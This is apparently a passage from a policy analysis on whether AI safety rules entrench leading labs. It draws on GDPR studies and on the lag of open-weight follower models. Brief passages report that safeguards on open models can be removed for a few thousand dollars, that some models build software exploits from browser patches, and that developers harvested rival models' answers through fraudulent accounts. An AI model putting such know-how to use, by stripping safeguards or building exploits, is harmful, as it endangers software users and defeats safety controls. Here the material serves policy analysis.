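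Neither study has a clean comparison group, because GDPR also changed how sites outside the EU behaved. Johnson and colleagues have only one scan from before the deadline, so they can't show the earlier trend from their own data. Peukert and colleagues have a year of earlier data, and they also checked piracy sites, which already operate in a legal gray area. Those sites showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the law caused the change elsewhere. But both studies count contacts, so they don't show whether Google charged more afterward or whether its rivals lost much money.

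The pattern may also be specific to the web. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on the distribution of tracking tools in apps on the UK Google Play Store.

### Why sites kept the largest suppliers

Johnson and Shriver's slides on this research, *Data minimization & concentration*, list three ways a privacy law could favor large firms. One is the fixed cost of compliance, which takes a smaller share of a large firm's budget. The others are consent and the choices of business customers.

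The economists James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker made the consent argument in a 2015 model, before GDPR existed. If reading and accepting a privacy notice takes a minute, a user will probably accept one from a company whose services he uses every day, but may refuse one from a site he visits once. A company with many services can also cover them all with a single request, whereas ten specialized firms would each have to make their own. So a rule that applies equally to all firms can still hurt small and new ones most. According to the legal overview *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), GDPR likewise favors companies that deal directly with consumers over advertising firms that don't.

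Business customers have a different reason to prefer large suppliers. Under GDPR, a website can be jointly responsible for a supplier's privacy violation, and users can sue the website over it. If a website can't check a small supplier's practices, the easiest way to reduce the risk is to drop that supplier. Peukert and colleagues suggest that websites also expect large suppliers to be better able to survive a legal challenge.

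The evidence fits this second explanation better. Concentration rose by the same 25 points among sites that used a consent tool as among those that didn't, so the websites' choices seem to have mattered more than the users'. It also rose by 19% among suppliers likely to use personal data, compared with 6% among the others, as we would expect if legal risk was driving the websites' choices. This is only a weak test of the consent explanation, though, because many sites in 2018 contacted their suppliers before the user had agreed to anything.

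Legal risk can't be the whole explanation either. A site that has to drop two of its fourteen suppliers will drop the least useful ones, and Google's products may have been better.

Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020. Concentration may have fallen back because websites worked out how to comply, or because they stopped worrying about being fined. In the second case, strict enforcement would have made the effect on small suppliers larger and longer-lasting.

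### The missing apps

The most dramatic claim about GDPR is that it drove out about a third of the apps available in Google's Play Store and cut the number of new ones by 47%. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reached this conclusion in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* after tracking 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. Using a model of demand, they estimated that consumers would in the long run lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

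The study compares Google's app store before and after GDPR, because the law applies to any app with users in the EU and few apps were unaffected. Other changes during that period could also have contributed to the drop, and researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) found a major one. In December 2017, Google announced that it would remove apps that didn't meet newer technical requirements, after letting old ones accumulate for ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before GDPR took effect. In Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, the total held steady in the months around the GDPR deadline. Google's cleanup therefore probably explains much of the one-third drop in apps.

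The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because Janßen and colleagues show that it also happened in Apple's store. But it began before GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues expected this, since developers who know a law is coming will start fewer projects. A crowded market that was already slowing would show much the same pattern, though. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to halve the world's supply of new apps.

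The same paper has smaller but more direct evidence. In a 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey did not include developers who had gone out of business, so the true figures may be higher.

The paper also explains why losing new apps can matter more than losing old ones. The apps that left had few users. But a new app's success is hard to predict, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. A law that discourages many startups may therefore block some that would have become serious competitors.

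### Fewer venture deals

Jia, Jin and Wagman studied whether GDPR made it harder for young technology companies to raise money by comparing venture deals from 2014 to 2019 for companies in the EU, the United States and elsewhere. After GDPR took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US. The fall was about 30% for companies up to three years old and 31% for those that relied more on data, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

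Comparing Europe with the US is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a worldwide slump in investment would have hit both. But the comparison overstates Europe's loss if investors moved deals from Europe to the US. If each side had 100 deals a month and ten moved, Europe would have 90 and the US 110. Europe would then be 18% behind the US, although it had lost only 10% of its deals. US investment might also have boomed in 2018 for reasons unrelated to GDPR.

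A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), deals with part of this problem by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, on both sides of the Atlantic. Funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries relative to the others, which an American boom across all industries can't explain.

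The effect was largest in the first six months, and some of it continued for the next six. The data end in 2019, so we can't tell from these papers whether it lasted. Jia and colleagues found that foreign investors pulled back more than domestic ones, perhaps because they knew less about how local regulators would enforce the law. If so, part of the effect came from uncertainty, which should shrink as regulators publish guidance and decide cases.

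### Profits and the cost of data

The claim that GDPR spared big technology firms and hurt small ones comes largely from one research project, whose results changed a lot before publication. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies across 61 countries and 34 industries, before and after GDPR, by how much they depended on EU markets. In this version, profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% among companies that targeted the EU, according to Citi's *Financial consequences of the GDPR*. The researchers' summary in VoxEU, *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, reports no significant effect on large technology companies, while profits at small ones fell by twice the average.

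Large technology firms may have lost profits even though the estimated effect on them was not statistically significant. Tech Monitor reported from the same project that profits fell by 4.6% at large IT firms and by roughly 12% at small ones. There are few large technology firms, so the estimate for them is imprecise and a real loss may not show up as significant.

The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), reports a more modest effect, with technology firms' profits falling by 2.1% and their sales not falling. If sales held up, it is hard to argue that these firms lost many customers to Google. Their costs rose, which could still weaken a small firm over time.

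A study of costs also suggests that the average burden was small. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used cloud computing records to compare EU firms with similar American ones. After GDPR, the EU firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less. Demirer and colleagues calculate that firms would have cut back this much if data had become 22% more expensive. But most firms spend so little on data that their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

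This effect did last. A chart in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* shows a decline that was still deepening almost two years after GDPR took effect. The paper compares European and American firms, which may have been diverging for other reasons, a common weakness of such comparisons. Its cost estimate also treats data as one input among others, so it probably misses much of what small firms pay lawyers to interpret the law.

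Industry surveys report much higher compliance costs. Jiménez Hernández cites some that put the cost for a large organization at more than 40 times that for a small or medium-sized one. A large company is often several hundred times bigger than a small one, so the small one would still pay a larger share of its revenue. But the surveyed firms can't have been typical, because if all 20 million affected firms had paid even the surveys' lower figure, the total would have been about twice the EU's yearly output.

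### Staying small to stay exempt

GDPR shows what can happen when a rule covers small firms. Rules that exempt small firms cause a different problem by leading some to stop growing just below the size threshold.

The standard example of a size-sensitive rule is France, where many labor laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and share profits with staff. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a shortage just above. They compared this pattern with the one their economic model predicts without the threshold, and estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. They put the total loss at 3.4% of national income in their main case, and at 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. Those two figures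 depend heavily on the model. The bulge is visible in the data, although some firms may have stayed below 50 only on paper, for instance by splitting in two.

American accounting rules had a similar effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires listed companies to have an auditor check their internal financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some of these companies seemed to be trying to stay exempt. They invested less than comparable firms, paid out more cash to shareholders, and published more bad news, which keeps the share price down.

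In both cases, an incumbent above the threshold benefits because a possible challenger has decided not to grow. But the exemption also saves compliance costs for every firm that was never going to get near the threshold.

AI developers have less reason to stay below a revenue threshold than the companies that avoided Sarbanes-Oxley did. Those companies were mostly growing slowly, and an audit was expensive for them. Crossing SB 53's threshold probably adds little cost, and a company whose sales double every year will cross it in a few months anyway.

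A compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer decides in advance how large a training run will be. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the safety duties that apply above it are roughly estimated to cost €3.5 million a year. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about €15 million, could stop just short of the threshold. It would use about 10% less compute and avoid a yearly cost equal to almost a quarter of the cost of the run. Many developers would probably do this, and their models would be only slightly worse.

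Outsiders would struggle to tell whether developers were keeping training compute just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates of training compute are too rough to reveal a cluster of models at 9.9 × 10^24. The AI Office can ask developers for their records, though.

Since 2020, France has softened the effect of many of its size thresholds by applying the duties only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five years in a row. That delay would be far too long for AI, where a developer can go from unknown to leading in less time. Adding duties in steps, with a few at 5 × 10^24 operations and more at 10^25, would reduce the jump in duties without any delay, but it would also bring in smaller companies.

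### Newcomers that gained

Regulation can also help newcomers. If customers can't tell a careful startup from a careless one, they will buy from a company they have heard of. A common standard gives the careful startup a way to prove that it is careful. Standard terms can also save it from negotiating separately with every customer.

The best evidence from GDPR comes from the market it created for consent-management software. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) found fewer than 20 such products in use before the law. An Italian company, Iubenda, led the market, with more than 40% of the websites that used one. New competitors quickly reduced that lead, and by the end of 2020 one of them, Cookiebot, had 16% of the market in the countries GDPR covers. By December 2023, OneTrust led among the world's top million websites, with 27.6%.

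In Johnson and colleagues' data, the privacy category became 57% more concentrated by the end of 2018. Their list of suppliers dates from before GDPR and leaves out the new entrants, so this increase doesn't contradict the evidence that newcomers did well.

These winners were selling compliance, though. A law that creates a market for consent tools or AI auditors brings in new firms, but they don't compete with Google or OpenAI. Frey told Tech Monitor that patenting of GDPR-related technologies had accelerated, which is also a gain in the compliance market.

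It is much harder to find evidence that GDPR helped small firms compete with large ones by making customers trust them. None of the studies above tested this directly. In the market for website suppliers, customers shifted toward large firms, at least for a while.

### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

GDPR applied to over 20 million firms, most of them small. SB 53's full duties cover only a few large developers, and the EU's safety duties probably cover a dozen or two. So the most common story about GDPR, in which a small firm can't afford a lawyer, doesn't apply to most AI startups. It fits some American states' hiring and chatbot laws better, because several of those laws cover very small companies.

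GDPR also restricted what companies could sell. In the German survey, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. SB 53 makes a developer publish documents and report incidents but doesn't limit its use of data or its business model, so even a developer that has to comply should lose less than an advertising firm did under GDPR. GDPR's consent rules also favor well-known brands, and SB 53 has no such rules because individual users aren't asked to accept risks like biological weapons.

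Business customers' preference for large suppliers could carry over to AI, and exempting small developers from the law might not prevent it. Suppose a bank buys AI from a leading lab and from a small developer below every regulatory threshold. The lab sends the bank its safety framework, test results and incident policy, and the bank's purchasing department adds these to its standard questionnaire. The small developer then has to produce something similar or lose the sale, even though no regulator requires it to.

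GDPR affected even websites it didn't cover. Peukert and colleagues found that sites outside the EU with no EU audience cut their contacts with suppliers by 2.2%, compared with 7.6% for EU sites with EU visitors.

The effect should be weaker for frontier AI in California. Under GDPR a website could be liable for its supplier's violation, whereas SB 53 doesn't make a bank that uses a developer's model liable if the developer breaks its own framework. The bank may still worry about its reputation or an ordinary lawsuit. The pressure will probably be stronger in the EU. When the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, a company that sells hiring software, for example, will need a written agreement with its AI suppliers specifying the information they must provide. A small supplier without good documents may then be as unattractive as a small advertising firm was in 2018.

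As of December 2026, nobody seems to have documented customers demanding frontier-style safety documents from exempt developers. This is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, since SB 53 is 11 months old and purchasing questionnaires are private. A researcher could look for it by comparing exempt developers' share of sales to banks and hospitals, which worry about legal risk, with their share of sales to other startups, which mostly don't. If only their share of sales to banks and hospitals fell after January 2026, the GDPR pattern would be repeating.

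If that happens, raising the thresholds won't help, because the small developers are already exempt. A short standard form that large customers agreed to accept from small suppliers might help more. It would take a startup a few days' work, and a careful startup could show it to customers who have never heard of the company.

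## How fast follower developers catch up

A safety rule can protect leading AI developers from competition only if their rivals find it hard to overcome. In 2026 several companies with far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic came within months of the leaders' models and let anyone download their own. If a follower developer (a company whose models trail the most capable ones by months or more) can get that close on a small budget, a rule that costs a few million dollars a year is unlikely to keep it out. This is a good argument against the claim that safety rules entrench the leaders, but a follower can match a leader's test scores without winning the leader's customers.

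### The measured lag

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This method favors open models because it counts them as caught up if they have roughly a 5% chance of being better. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

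*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), uses a newer index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model on the index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, but this method counts another day of lag each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

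Government testers have found longer lags. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also looked only at these capabilities.

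| Date in 2026 | Measured by | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |

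The lag has no clear trend. Epoch AI's average rose from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026, while AISI's cyber estimate has fallen since the start of 2025, when it was six to ten months. On Artificial Analysis's measures, the leading open model was 3.4 months behind in June (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*) and about three months behind in December. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thinks the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading lab jumps ahead by finding something new, such as reasoning models, and the others then work out how it was done.

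Benchmarks probably make follower developers look closer to the leaders than they are. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index in October so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers, open models went from 3 points behind to 12. The new index also tests different skills, which may explain part of the change. But Epoch AI has also found that open models do worse on private tests, and suspects that their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

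Estimates of the gap can vary widely with the choice of index. In July, Axios covered Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's.

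Those figures show how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. scaling01 treats how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level as a separate question. He forecast that Chinese developers would need roughly 9 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. They may have taken only seven, because by November Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's newer index, and scaling01 had estimated that Fable 5 and Mythos Preview were about equal. The same might not be true on Epoch AI's index.

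### Why followers are fast

A follower can learn what works from the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several labs produced their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first, o1, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months. Followers learn from published papers and from researchers who change jobs, and sometimes they only need to know that something can be done. But the leaders read the followers' papers too, so copying can't fully explain how companies with a tenth of the compute stay so close.

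Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about 11 times as much. xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower, so leading developers can also use compute inefficiently.

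Distillation, or training on another model's answers, probably helps followers most, because leaders have no stronger rival to copy. Developers could train other models to reason with only about 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, though probably not ten times.

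Distillation works less well on smaller models. When researchers distilled R1 into Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition test, close to R1's 79.8%, but the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A follower also needs to do its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns some skills only by trial and error.

It is hard to tell how much of the catch-up comes from unauthorized copying of the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China wrote that federal investigations had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers. Those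 findings support the accusations but don't show how much worse the developers' models would be without distillation.

The Qwen experiment began with an open-weight model that Alibaba had already paid to train. A startup can do the same and skip most of the cost of training, as long as someone keeps releasing the weights of good models. But Alibaba has shown signs of moving toward closed releases, and the House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

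### Cheap models and missing revenue

American companies already use the followers' models. Airbnb told the House committees that customized versions of Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. The committees also cited Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

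Price is a large part of the attraction. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. Mozilla has an interest in this claim because it promotes open models, but the companies that told Congress why they use Chinese models had little reason to publicize that use.

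Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese developers' free model weights on servers in the United States, and neither company had paid the developers anything. Adoption can therefore grow quickly without funding a developer's next training run, and sales figures will understate how much competition the leaders face. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state funds and subsidized compute.

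A follower three months behind on a benchmark is much further behind in sales. Anthropic's revenue has passed $65 billion a year, according to SemiAnalysis, compared with the $4.5 billion projected for 2025. The leaders can spend this money on more compute. In 2025, Anthropic already spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, combined.

A developer also needs chips to answer customers' requests, and Epoch AI finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company that releases its model's weights can let users or cloud providers run the model, but then it doesn't get the income from doing so. A lower price per token can also make a model look cheaper than it is. Kimi K3, for example, reasons less efficiently than American models, according to scaling01, so it may need more tokens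 for the same answer.

Trust is another obstacle, at least for Chinese developers. The House chairs compared Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove from American networks. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, so a cautious company might avoid Chinese models even before Congress acts. The chairs complained that American developers offered no alternative with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility, and Amazon released Ergo 11 days later.

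Followers also can't use or distill models that the leaders haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it, and the public didn't get a comparable model until June. If a lab's unreleased models speed up its research, its lead could grow while the gap between released models stays at four months.

### Compliance costs and training costs

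Compute looks like a much larger barrier to reaching the frontier than safety law, although AEI calls estimates of compliance costs notoriously unreliable. Its example is a California rule on privacy risk assessments. The official estimate was 120 hours of work in the first year, while Claude and Grok, prompted to act as compliance officers, produced estimates of 400 to 580 hours.

The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* puts compliance with New York's RAISE Act at 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. The document, posted on Claude's website, is unverified and may well be a chatbot's work too. At €200 an hour, the first year would cost at most €560,000, before any fees for outside evaluators. The earlier rough figure of €3.5 million a year for the EU's safety chapter is a reasonable high estimate.

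The table compares both figures with the cost of three training runs, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and the price assumed earlier, about €14 million per 10^25 operations.

| Model | Cost of final training run | Compliance at €560,000 | Compliance at €3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | €8 million | 7% of the run | 43% |
| GPT-5 | €92 million | 0.6% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | €700 million | 0.08% | 0.5% |

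Compliance costs are negligible for a leading developer, and even smaller relative to its total spending than these percentages suggest, because labs use more compute on experiments than on final training runs. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent thousands of times the higher compliance estimate on compute and infrastructure.

A cost of 43% would be a serious expense for an efficient follower. But neither SB 53 nor the EU's safety duties would have imposed it on a model trained with as little compute as Kimi K2.5, which falls below the thresholds of both. The argument from fast followers is therefore a little circular, because safety rules don't hold back low-compute challengers partly because the rules exempt them. If lawmakers lowered the thresholds to cover such models, a fixed cost would most burden the companies that had learned to do more with less compute.

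Export controls on chips are more likely than safety regulation to protect leading American developers. Chips are what Chinese followers lack most, and Epoch AI expects the controls to help keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years. Congress and the White House have national security reasons for the controls, but being unable to buy chips holds Moonshot back far more than having to write a safety document would.

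### How soon a dangerous capability spreads

Because followers catch up quickly, entrenchment is less likely, but dangerous capabilities also soon reach developers the safety laws don't cover. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its cyber capabilities. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone could download Zhipu's model, and removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in compute.

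Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

Five months may be too short an estimate for cyber capabilities in general. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a wider set of tests. CAISI found that Kimi K3, despite its strong results on general benchmarks, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at building exploits, but it based this finding on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. A follower can match a leader at one dangerous skill long before it matches the leader at most others, and that one skill may be enough to create a safety risk.

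Lawmakers have trouble working at this speed. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which is longer than most of the measured lags. A developer below the thresholds could release an equally capable model before the leaders had to follow the new requirements. The White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

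Rules for leading labs can still help. If a leading lab has to report that its model can break into common software, other companies get perhaps four to seven months to fix the flaws before an open model can find them. The warning only helps those who act on it, and hospitals and small firms may not be able to move that fast. Defenders can also use open models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

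### Rules aimed at followers

Leaders may want protection more when followers catch up quickly. Suppose a leader earns an extra $500 million a month from having the best model until an open-weight model matches it. If that takes four months, the leader earns an extra $2 billion. A rule that slowed followers by two months would be worth another $1 billion, hundreds of times what compliance might cost. Salop and Scheffman's formula also supports this, because raising rivals' costs increases prices more when the rivals have a larger market share.

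Transparency laws like SB 53 would do little to slow follower developers. Limits on distillation or open weights would slow them more, so a leading company's proposals for such limits deserve more suspicion.

There is some evidence that leading developers have influenced policy on distillation. Anthropic complained publicly about Chinese labs, the House committees consulted frontier developers, and the chairs recommended penalizing "illicit extraction". But governments might punish the use of fake accounts to get around a company's terms anyway. The chairs' first recommendation was also to build American open-weight models, which would compete with the closed labs, so the committees were probably not simply serving OpenAI and Anthropic.

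A distillation rule that only penalized fraud would affect few honest developers. A general ban on training with another model's answers would also apply to American projects such as Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Such a ban could let a leading developer sell answers to a startup and then forbid the startup to train on them.

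A ban on open weights would help closed labs most, because it would remove their cheapest competition. Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). There is a real safety case for some limit if an open model can build exploits as well as Mythos Preview could. But a limit based on tested capabilities would cover far fewer models than a ban on all open weights, or on all Chinese ones, and would apply equally to Amazon. None of these rules would stop a criminal from using a copy he already had.

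Leaders can also slow followers without any new law. A lab that withholds a model from the public because it is dangerous also prevents rivals from training on the model's answers. Anthropic had a plausible safety reason to withhold Mythos Preview, and doing so also protected the company's lead.
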